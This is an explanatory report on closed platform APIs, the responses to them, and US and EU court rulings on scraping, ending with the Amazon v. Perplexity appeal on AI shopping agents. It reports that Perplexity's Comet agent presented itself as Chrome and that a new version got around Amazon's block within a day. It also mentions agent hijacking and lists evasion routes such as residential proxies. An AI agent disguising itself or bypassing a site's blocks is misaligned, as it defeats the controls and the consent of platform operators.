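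The researchers conclude that 22% of the clients' users left Reddit permanently, but their figures can't establish this. Daily activity also falls if people stay but comment less often. Any fixed group of accounts tends to shrink over time, and the study had no similar group that kept its app for comparison. People who stopped on June 30 or in the two weeks after it made up just under 8% of the sample. The sample also includes people who first posted in the forums after the shutdown, which lowers the estimate because they clearly had not left over it by then.

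The study found no effect on Reddit as a whole, which rules out a mass departure but not a small one. The ten large forums most popular with the sample averaged 127,200 daily users before the change and 126,725 after it, but these numbers varied so much from day to day that the comparison could easily have missed a loss of 2%. The researchers' estimates imply that the clients had about 1.8 million daily users. If 22% of them had left, Reddit would have lost only about 0.5% of its 73 million daily users.

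Volunteer moderators had more to lose than most users. Many relied on the closed clients for tools that Reddit's official app lacked, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). Reddit had promised that moderation tools and bots would keep free access, but moderators still lost tools built into an app if its developer could not pay. Almost 7,000 forums went private in protest on June 12, and Reddit replaced moderators who refused to reopen large forums. The protest makes it harder to compare Reddit before and after the API change. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes an experiment under way in a climate-sceptic forum at the time. The forum did not join the protest, but the researchers thought the disruption elsewhere might have changed its traffic and discussions.

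### Rules and prices in late 2026

In February 2026, X announced a move to pay-per-use pricing, and it added the change to its developer terms in April. According to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026), only public utility apps kept free access, and other active users of the free plan received a single $10 voucher. At half a cent per post, that pays for reading 2,000 posts. Duong notes that most commercial users still need an Enterprise contract.

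The new prices help small users much more than large ones. Reading 10,000 posts costs $50, half the price of the cheapest paid plan in 2023, but reading a million still costs $5,000. Xpoz (2026), which resells social media data, found in October that X had left its prices per request unchanged since August and had raised the monthly cap from 2 million to 3 million post reads. A researcher who wanted the old academic allowance of 10 million would therefore have to negotiate a contract.

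Two of X's newer rules directly affect automated behaviour. Developers buy credits in advance, and X's *How billing works* states that requests fail once the credits run out. This limits how much a malfunctioning agent can do. At 1.5 cents per post without a link, an agent with $50 of credit could publish about 3,300 posts before it stopped, unless someone topped up the account. X has also removed following and liking from its self-serve plans, according to Blotato's *X (Twitter) API Pricing* (2026). Removing an operation prevents even a single unwanted use of it, which neither a rate limit nor a price can do. The removal applies only to the API, though, so an agent working in a browser can still follow accounts and like posts.

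Bundzylo's 2026 guide still gives Reddit's 2023 rate.

### Ways round a closed API

Someone who loses API access can respond in several ways, which differ in cost and legal risk. The legal risks given below are approximate because they depend on the country, the data and the contract, and because courts have disagreed in suits against scrapers.

| Response | Main cost | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
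| Paying the platform | The listed price or a negotiated fee | Low while the use stays within the contract |
| Closing down | The product or study itself | Very low, unless the platform demands deletion of old data |
| Scraping without logging in | Engineering work, repeated when the site changes | Disputed, though the scraper may have accepted no account terms |
| Buying from a data reseller | A fee, sometimes below the official price | Falls mainly on the reseller, but the buyer may have privacy duties |
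| Routing requests through residential addresses | Fees for relays, on top of the cost of scraping | Higher, since a disguise suggests that the operator knew it was unwelcome |
| Using the users' own sessions | Little money, but users risk their accounts | Users may breach their terms, and the developer may also face claims |
| Moving to another platform | Lost audience, data and history | Low |

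Reddit sold access to AI developers in deals worth more than $200 million over three years, according to Waltenberger and colleagues. The companies whose data collection had prompted the new prices had large enough budgets to keep their access, while Apollo closed.

Mimizuka and colleagues report that many researchers with less money turned to scraping without permission, and that some asked volunteers to donate their own data. Data donation respects users' consent, but it covers only people who agree to take part.

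Resellers can provide X's data for less than X charges, if buyers are willing to rely on them. Xpoz charges $20 a month for enough credits to run about 3,750 queries on X. Each query costs roughly half a cent, which is what X charges to read one post, so Xpoz is cheaper whenever a query returns more than one post. TweetScout, a competitor, says in *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026) that third-party providers cost a fraction of the official price for most read-heavy work. Both companies profit from this comparison, but their existence shows that X's official price does not determine what buyers pay for its data. Buyers who use resellers may also never appear in X's records, which makes the API less useful for tracking who is collecting what.

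Many users moved to other platforms for a few weeks, but the migration then faded. Lemmy, a small alternative to Reddit, grew from 1,385 active users to about 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000 in the following months. Most users of the clients that shut down stayed on Reddit because its content and communities were there.

Little of this record covers people who hid what they were doing. App developers who shut down announce it publicly, but operators who switch to disguised scraping have good reason not to answer surveys. The closures therefore provide fairly strong evidence that known products stop when a platform revokes their access, but very little evidence about how many unidentified operators carried on.

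Some Reddit users kept their old clients working after July 1 by obtaining their own API keys and modifying the apps. Waltenberger and colleagues considered this group too small to affect their results because the process was complicated. A browser agent working in the user's own session makes a similar workaround much easier.

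## Court rulings on scraping, from Power Ventures to the present

A platform can ask a court to order an operator to stop when the platform's technical barriers fail. The United States has no single law on unwanted automated access, so platforms combine several claims. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the court asks whether the operator had permission to access a computer. A contract claim depends on whether the operator agreed to the platform's terms, and a trespass claim usually depends on whether the software harmed the platform's servers. Copyright law adds a claim for bypassing a barrier that protects copyrighted work.

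Many leading rulings come from California, where many platforms are based. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has decided the most important CFAA cases on scraping. Its rulings bind federal trial courts in those states but not elsewhere.

### Revoking permission by letter

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* established that a platform can end an operator's permission by sending a letter. The facts here come from the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the case, *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), named after Power's chief executive. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008, it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on the user's Facebook profile, and in many cases messages then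 went to the user's friends. Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 emails as a result. Like a browser agent, Power acted in users' accounts with their consent.

Facebook learned of the promotion on December 1 and sent a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to others. Facebook sued on December 20, and Power ended the promotion in late January.

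The court held that Power had not violated the CFAA before Facebook sent its cease-and-desist letter, because Power could reasonably have treated the users' consent as permission. After the letter, that consent was no longer enough. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank throws him out and bans him, the friend's key doesn't entitle him to return. Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it.

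The court also limited what counts as unauthorized access. Breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself, and neither is getting around an IP address block, since a blocked visitor may not notice the block or may think a housemate caused it. Facebook won because it had written to Power individually and Power clearly understood the letter. Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, had written of turning the dispute into a "national battle that gets us huge attention". The judges left open whether terms of use could revoke permission automatically when someone breaks them.

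Facebook's letter cost little to send, but the case that followed took ten years. The trial court first awarded Facebook $3,031,350 in statutory damages. The Ninth Circuit rejected a separate claim about misleading emails and limited damages to the period after the letter. According to an update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016), the award then fell to almost $80,000, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in January 2019. By then, Power had been out of business for nearly eight years, but Vachani was still personally liable because he had thought of the promotion and directed it.

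The ruling seemed to let platforms stop any known company's browser agent by sending the company a letter. That changed when the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) that the shopper, not the agent's developer, had "accessed" Amazon (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026).

### Gates up or down

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant had not violated the CFAA by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, a person "exceeds authorized access" by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, and looking at permitted information with a bad motive is not a violation. The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it.

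The Court worried that a broader reading would turn millions of people into criminals for breaking rules on computer use. Platforms' terms contain many such rules. If every breach were a crime, a customer who let an agent compare prices on a site that forbids agents would risk prosecution.

In a footnote quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* concludes that it is still uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter can close a gate, although its author expects courts to read the metaphor narrowly. *Power Ventures* is still good authority for the view that a letter can revoke access to pages behind a login.

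*Van Buren* may also make it harder for a platform to recover money. A private CFAA claim based on financial loss requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook met this threshold with the hours its staff spent investigating and responding. But in *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described the losses that the law covers as "technological harms", such as corrupted files. An agent that only reads pages rarely corrupts files, so its operator has a plausible defence even if the agent was barred from accessing those pages.

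### hiQ's injunction

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* tested whether the CFAA applies to pages that anyone can read. hiQ Labs was a small company that collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. Its products included Keeper, which predicted which employees competitors might recruit, and Skill Mapper, which summarised a workforce's skills.

According to the Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), hiQ had been working around LinkedIn's defences since May 2014. It varied the delay between requests, changed its user-agent strings and obtained new IP addresses from other companies. It also hired contractors, known as "turkers", to check profiles while logged in. When LinkedIn restricted their accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones.

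By spring 2017, hiQ had ban rates of 99% or more. One of its data scientists anonymously asked LinkedIn for API access, and LinkedIn refused. LinkedIn was developing a similar product, and a marketing director there wrote that she liked "knocking out the competition" because it made her work easier. About a month later, on May 23, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter.

hiQ responded by suing LinkedIn. On August 14, 2017, Judge Edward Chen granted a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order made before trial. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter, remove its barriers to hiQ's access to public profiles and put up no new ones. This reversed the usual position, in which a platform may refuse automated visitors as it likes.

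hiQ did not have to prove its whole case to get this order. Because losing access threatened its survival, and the judge thought LinkedIn had much less at stake, hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" about who was legally right. It also had to show that an injunction would serve the public interest.

LinkedIn appealed to the Ninth Circuit and lost in 2019. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2021 and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit again upheld the injunction in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*.

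The judges divided computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. They put public LinkedIn profiles in the first group, where there is no permission to grant or withdraw. If a site in that group singles out one visitor and refuses them, the judges reasoned, people would ordinarily call this a ban, not a lack of authorization. Congress had compared the offence to breaking and entering, which doesn't describe reading a page that anyone with a browser can open. *Power Ventures* was different because Facebook kept its members' data behind a username and password.

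The Ninth Circuit also thought hiQ might be able to show that LinkedIn had wrongfully interfered with hiQ's contracts with customers such as eBay and Capital One. LinkedIn claimed to be protecting its members' privacy, but it sold tools that let recruiters follow members without their knowledge. The judges feared that companies like LinkedIn might create information monopolies if they could choose who collects public data "on any basis". LinkedIn could still use anti-bot measures against attackers, the judges said.

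Under this ruling, a platform that wants to keep AI agents out has a legal reason to require a login, because a login turns an open page into one that needs permission. But a login also hides the page from search engines and casual visitors, so a shop that needs strangers to find its products cannot easily require one.

### LinkedIn's contract ruling and the settlement

hiQ wound down in 2018 despite the injunction, after its investors withdrew and its employees left. It blamed the uncertainty LinkedIn had created, but before LinkedIn's letter arrived, it already had less than six months of cash left and was having trouble renewing existing customers. *Court Dissolves hiQ’s Injunction Against LinkedIn*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that publicity from the lawsuit or new privacy rules may also have driven customers away.

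hiQ stopped operating in 2018, but LinkedIn did not learn this until August 2021, according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Says Analytics Company In Scraping Fight Quietly Shuttered In 2018*. The best-known ruling in favour of scraping came more than three years after hiQ closed. In August 2022, Judge Chen dissolved the injunction because hiQ no longer had a business to protect.

Later that year, Judge Chen ruled on LinkedIn's contract claim. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions, and it had known since at least 2015 that the agreement prohibited scraping. hiQ pointed out that LinkedIn warned members that others might copy their public data, but Chen replied that this warning did not permit anyone to collect the data by prohibited means. He also held hiQ responsible for the turkers' fake accounts because the turkers, though independent contractors,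 had acted on its behalf.

hiQ still had two defences to put to a jury. It argued that LinkedIn had given up its right to object by tolerating the scraping, as Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022) explains. LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015 and even received awards there. Its other defence was estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from going back on conduct that someone else relied on. Judge Chen thought a reasonable jury could accept either defence. A platform that wants to enforce its terms should therefore probably object soon after it learns of a breach.

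No jury heard the case. In December 2022, the companies settled, and the court entered the terms they had proposed in LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022):

- hiQ owed LinkedIn $500,000, and both sides gave up any other claim for money.
- hiQ could not collect data from LinkedIn by automated means, whether logged in or not, without written permission.
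- hiQ had to delete its LinkedIn data and the software it used to collect or analyse it.
- The ban also covered hiQ's officers and employees, and anyone working with them, as far as the law allowed.

hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, based on its data collection and its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The companies agreed to these statements, and the court made no findings on them. They therefore set no precedent, as Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, pointed out.

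hiQ obtained a court order opening LinkedIn's public pages and a strong appeal ruling on the CFAA. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About* data scraping argues that the settlement leaves that ruling intact. But the appeal court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions, and it did not consider LinkedIn's contract claim.

LinkedIn won on its contract claim and obtained a permanent ban on hiQ's scraping, but this took five and a half years, and hiQ had already closed by then. LinkedIn did not establish that reading public pages is hacking. In his comments on the blog post *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), law professor Eric Goldman explains that the contract ruling mattered so much because hiQ could keep scraping only if it defeated every one of LinkedIn's claims.

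### When a contract binds the visitor

A platform suing for breach of contract doesn't have to show that its site was gated, but it must show that the visitor agreed to its terms. Clicking to accept the terms when opening an account normally creates an agreement. The platform will find it harder to show that someone who only opened a public page agreed to terms linked at the bottom, though by sending a letter it can at least prove that the visitor knew of them.

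LinkedIn says its agreement covers visitors as well as members, but the Ninth Circuit observed in 2022 that LinkedIn had not explained how it could enforce the agreement against hiQ after closing hiQ's account. A platform that bans an account may therefore make its terms harder to enforce against the account holder.

Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted Meta's terms. In January 2024, Judge Chen, who had also handled the hiQ case, ruled that those terms did not prohibit scraping public data while logged out. Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and the judge rejected Meta's argument that the scraping ban continued to bind Bright Data after it closed its accounts. Meta dropped the case the following month.

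The ruling depended on Meta's wording, so another platform could try to write broader terms. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's suit against the same company, Bright Data, on a more basic ground, though he let X seek permission to amend its complaint. X had tried to use state law, including contract law, to stop Bright Data from copying and selling public posts. But X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Alsup reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system under which it could forbid copying that federal law might allow. He held that federal copyright law therefore pre-empted, or overrode, these claims.

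This reasoning could also threaten X's $15,000 charge per million posts, at least for public posts. It should matter less for an agent that buys goods or sends messages, because a rule against automated purchases has little to do with copying. A platform's contract may therefore be stronger against agents that act than against programs that only read. Other judges may disagree with Judge Alsup, since one trial court's ruling doesn't bind another.

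If an agent works in a customer's account, the customer has accepted the terms but the developer may not have. The platform can close the account or, in theory, sue the customer for breach. It might also argue that the developer induced customers to break their contracts. The ruling on hiQ's turkers, who were human contractors, may also help a platform when a company directs people to open accounts, but it did not decide who is responsible for what software does.

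### Trespass and harm to servers

Trespass to chattels is an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property. Platforms began using it against bots because a server is property and every request uses some of its capacity.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), an auction comparison website sent a crawler to eBay. The crawler produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, according to Pattison and colleagues. The court granted an injunction even though eBay had not shown that the crawler damaged its machines. It treated the servers as private property that eBay opened to the public on conditions. It also worried that if Bidder's Edge could continue, other sites would do the same and the combined load would become serious.

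California's Supreme Court took a narrower view of trespass to chattels in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), holding that it requires actual or threatened harm to the property. A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel objected to the messages, but they did not damage or slow its computers, so it lost.

These rulings support different outcomes, and the Ninth Circuit did not choose between them in 2022. It said only that scraping beyond a website owner's consent may be trespass, at least when it causes demonstrable harm.

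A platform can prove harm more easily against a popular product than against one agent. Suppose a platform receives a billion requests a day. The 1.5% share in the eBay case would equal 15 million requests. At 800 requests per shopping errand, the pessimistic figure used earlier, a product would reach that share with 18,750 errands a day. A single errand by one person's agent would account for less than a millionth of the day's traffic. Even 15 million extra requests might not slow a well-equipped platform, in which case *Hamidi* would support the developer's case.

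The claims apply differently to three common ways of using a platform:

| Conduct | CFAA in the Ninth Circuit | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages while logged out | Probably no violation | Weak unless the operator accepted terms that cover it |
| Using fake accounts to reach private pages | Strong, especially after a letter | Strong, though pre-emption may protect some copying |
| Acting in a customer's real account | Depends on who "accesses" the platform | Clearer against the customer than the developer |

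### The anti-circumvention claim

Platforms have turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) partly because of the weaknesses of the other claims. Section 1201 of this 1998 law forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also forbids selling tools made mainly for this purpose. Congress had copy-protected films and music in mind, but the law defines circumvention to include avoiding or bypassing a measure as well as decrypting a work.

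To win a circumvention claim, a platform has to show that its pages contain copyrighted work, that its barrier controls access to that work, and that the defendant got past the barrier without the copyright owner's authority. It doesn't have to show a contract or damage to its servers. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If every request counted as a separate act, damages for a million requests would be at least $200 million, more than 13,000 times what a scraper would owe under X's terms for a million posts. Defendants would probably dispute that way of counting.

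In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells copies of search results, alleging that it had bypassed SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is a person using a browser. Reddit had made a similar claim that October against SerpApi, two other data-collection companies and Perplexity. Reddit's complaint was unusual because the barrier belonged to Google. Reddit alleged that the defendants had taken its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. It had created a test post that only Google could collect, and said the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

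Because anyone can read the pages for free, a defendant can answer these claims by arguing that an anti-bot system controls how visitors reach a page, not access to the work. Google would reply that the system does control access in the legal sense, because software cannot get the page without passing the test. If courts accept that reply, a platform could gain a legal barrier to scraping public pages that the CFAA treats as open. The claim would be weaker against shopping agents, because copyright does not protect facts such as prices and stock levels, although it may protect product photographs and reviews.

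Other new suits rely on older legal theories. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition, among other claims. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the allegations.

In January 2025, LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, a company that sold LinkedIn members' data, alleging that it used fake accounts. Proxycurl shut down that July. In October 2025, LinkedIn sued another seller, ProAPIs, which it accused of creating more than a million fake accounts. Proxycurl's closure suggests that a lawsuit can stop a small, identifiable company before any trial.

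### A comparison with the European Union

The EU's Database Directive of 1996 gives platforms a right that US law lacks. A company that invests substantially in collecting or presenting data can forbid others to extract a substantial part of the database, even if copyright does not protect its contents. The EU's Court of Justice limited this right in *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), holding that the extraction must threaten the company's chance of recovering its investment.

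The same court has also been more willing than Judge Alsup to allow contractual limits on scraping. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website. The court held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, its owner may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. National laws can differ considerably, and Spain treats contractual bans on collecting public data as void, according to the guest post on Eric Goldman's blog.

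A robots.txt file can also have more legal weight in the EU. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining, but the rights holder can opt out of most commercial mining by machine-readable means. The EU's privacy law covers personal data that people have made public, so a company that scrapes profiles while logged out may still break it. These rules mainly concern copying and personal data, so they provide less guidance on an agent that places an order at its user's request.

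### Who gets sued

Court cases are a poor sample of how operators respond to legal threats. Judgments rarely involve companies that comply with a cease-and-desist letter or operators the platform cannot find. Power and hiQ were both known companies that received a letter and chose to fight.

Their choice made economic sense. hiQ's chief executive said the whole business depended on LinkedIn's public profiles, so complying would have ended it. Suppose a company is worth V and can continue only by breaking a platform's terms. A court can't collect more than V from it, so the inequality given earlier becomes W + p·V < V. If the workaround costs $50,000 and the company is worth $1 million, evasion pays unless the chance of losing everything is above 95%. A large company with other business has much more to lose by defying a platform and much less to lose by complying.

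Personal liability can keep a penalty in force after a company closes, as it did for Vachani when Power shut down. Without it, a judgment may be worth little. hiQ agreed to pay $500,000 when it had no employees or active business, and an unidentified backer had been funding its legal fight.

The chance of a lawsuit also depends on which scrapers a platform chooses to pursue. LinkedIn's systems blocked about 95 million automated attempts to collect data each day, but the company generally did not pursue people who scraped public profiles. It acted against hiQ soon after its staff had identified hiQ as a competitor. An operator might reasonably have concluded that the risk came more from competing with LinkedIn than from scraping it.

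If a platform doesn't know who runs an agent, it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order internet companies to reveal the operator's identity. This takes time and may identify only a relay service, a stolen account, or an operator in a country that will not enforce the judgment. One defendant in Reddit's October 2025 suit was AWMProxy, which Reddit described as a former Russian botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

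Technical barriers don't require a site to identify the scraper. LinkedIn's anti-scraping system blocked visitors without knowing who they were, and hiQ already faced ban rates of at least 99% before LinkedIn's lawyers wrote to it.

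## The first appeal ruling on an AI agent: Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent Amazon had tried to keep out. This was the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon had warned Perplexity, then blocked the agent and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Under *Power Ventures*, those steps seemed enough to make any further visit by the agent illegal. The judges decided the appeal on the meaning of "accesses", so it mattered whose computer was sending requests to Amazon.

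### A year of warnings

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) traced the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. Perplexity agreed to stop placing orders this way and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

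In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which worked in customers' own Amazon accounts. Amazon noticed the Assistant in early August and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon introduced a technical block. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block within 24 hours.

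According to Amazon, Perplexity backed down when it held the accounts but resisted when its customers held them. Perplexity may have had other reasons for the change, but a similar distinction later decided the appeal.

Much of the argument was about how Comet identified itself. Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so that the Assistant looked like a person shopping. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. An accurate string would have let Amazon shut the Assistant out of customers' accounts, which gave Perplexity a strong reason not to send one. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's block.

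Sending Chrome's user-agent string doesn't prove deceit. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis by a former Mozilla employee, points out that Vivaldi and Brave often send it too, because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. When an agent sends it, though, the string conceals both the choice of browser and the fact that software is doing the clicking.

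Kaba's letter of October 31, 2025 gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. He complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and didn't offer to add items to an existing delivery. He also cited reports that attackers could hijack the Assistant and steal data. Perplexity replied publicly that large corporations were using legal threats to block innovation, and called this "bullying". Amazon sued on November 4. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument in the lawsuit that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

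### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, after indicating at a hearing that the decision was close. In a short written order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon met the CFAA's $5,000 loss requirement by counting the hours its employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet.

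The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's protected systems or helping others do so. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, it applied to any program in Comet that could act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on other companies' websites for a user. Perplexity also had to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages. Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong, but she refused.

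Chesney suspended the order for seven days, and Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit then paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), so no court order ever kept Comet off Amazon.

In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) criticised Chesney for not asking whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant using a borrowed login. He also found her treatment of the public interest circular. Perplexity had argued that an injunction would harm consumer choice, and she answered that the public has an interest in preventing unauthorized access, but the companies were disputing whether the access was unauthorized.

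### How Comet shops

The appeal turned on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks it to buy a 12-pack of paper towels on Amazon:

1. The customer types the request into Comet, which runs on their own computer.
2. The browser asks Amazon's server for a page. With the request it sends a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issued at login and uses to recognise the customer. Ordinary browsers do this too.
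3. Amazon sends the page to the customer's computer, and the browser displays it.
4. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
5. An AI model on those servers chooses the next action, such as clicking on a product, and sends the instruction back.
6. The Assistant clicks, the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete.

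Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The customer's password stays on the customer's device, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations. Information from Amazon, including any private details on the screen, still reaches Perplexity, but it goes through the customer's computer first.

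The judges quoted EFF's description because they thought it explained the system most clearly. They also noted that the companies' descriptions matched it on the main point, that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers.

### Who enters the store

To keep its injunction, Amazon had to show that it would probably win at trial. A CFAA claim of this kind requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused the required loss. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, writing for a panel of three, found that Amazon would probably fail on access, so he did not consider authorization or loss. His argument has five steps:

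1. Accessing a computer means entering it, or entering a part of it such as a folder or database. This definition comes from *Van Buren*.
2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. In law that includes companies but not software, so the Assistant cannot itself commit the offence.
3. Perplexity is a company and could commit it by using the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. But receiving screenshots from a customer's computer and sending instructions back do not, by themselves, amount to entry.
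4. The customer is therefore the one who enters, with the Assistant's help.
5. Any remaining doubt favours Perplexity. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and under the "rule of lenity" courts resolve real ambiguity in such a statute against liability.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Amazon's lawyer argued at the hearing that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer, so the customer could not be acting alone. Amazon also quoted Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout.

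Amazon's point about the connection is true but weaker than it seems. Educated Guesswork explains that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, and the agent would then keep shopping with the connection cut. Amazon would presumably object just as much to that agent. Perplexity could also keep controlling the model through software updates, so where the model runs is a poor guide to who is responsible for what it does.

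A lack of direct contact can't settle the question by itself either. Someone who hijacks a stranger's computer and uses it to break into a bank has surely entered the bank's system, although only the stranger's computer contacted it. Educated Guesswork gives a milder example, in which a browser company relays its own requests to websites through its customers' browsers. It suggests that most technologists would say the company was visiting those sites. Smith left room for such cases by declining to decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers.

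Amazon pressed this point when it asked for a rehearing. It argued that a customer might say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software would then choose Amazon, present the stored login and click through the secured pages. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon said such a customer "never chose to visit the Amazon store". This case is harder for Smith's reasoning because the customer in the opinion tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon. Such requests will probably become more common as people leave more decisions to agents.

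Smith applied the rule of lenity out of concern for customers. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who asked it to could be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with Comet. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, he wrote, it was new and far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

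### *Power Ventures* and the California claim

Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*. Smith answered that the judges in that case had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. He did not hold that a letter fails to revoke permission. On his reasoning, Perplexity's permission didn't matter because Perplexity had never accessed Amazon.

The distinction is weak as he explained it, since he conceded that the earlier opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. Power's switching of IP addresses, which he didn't mention, supports the distinction somewhat better because it suggests that Power's own machines were connecting to Facebook. McCarthy distinguishes the cases differently, arguing that Power copied members' information into a competing service and used their contacts to advertise itself, whereas a Comet customer is still just shopping.

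Perplexity's preferred precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial judge refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. Smith also found this comparison imperfect, because the Assistant seems to do more than collect data passively.

Amazon also sued under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" it to be accessed. The law's definition of access includes causing input to a computer, so it seems to fit a company whose servers choose each click better than the federal law does. Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader, but he rejected this claim for the same reason as the federal one, that the customer accesses Amazon, not Perplexity. He did not separately explain why sending the instructions doesn't cause the access,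 so this may be the easiest part of the ruling for Amazon to challenge later.

### Amazon's evidence of harm

An injunction also depends on whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Amazon said the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". Smith called the evidence for this weak. He compared it with a case in which customs officers had detained goods that a company had already promised to new customers, and the damage to the company's reputation was obvious. A worse shopping experience is harder to measure, and customers who chose to use the Assistant might not blame Amazon for it.

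He was also unimpressed by the evidence on security. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since dealt with them.

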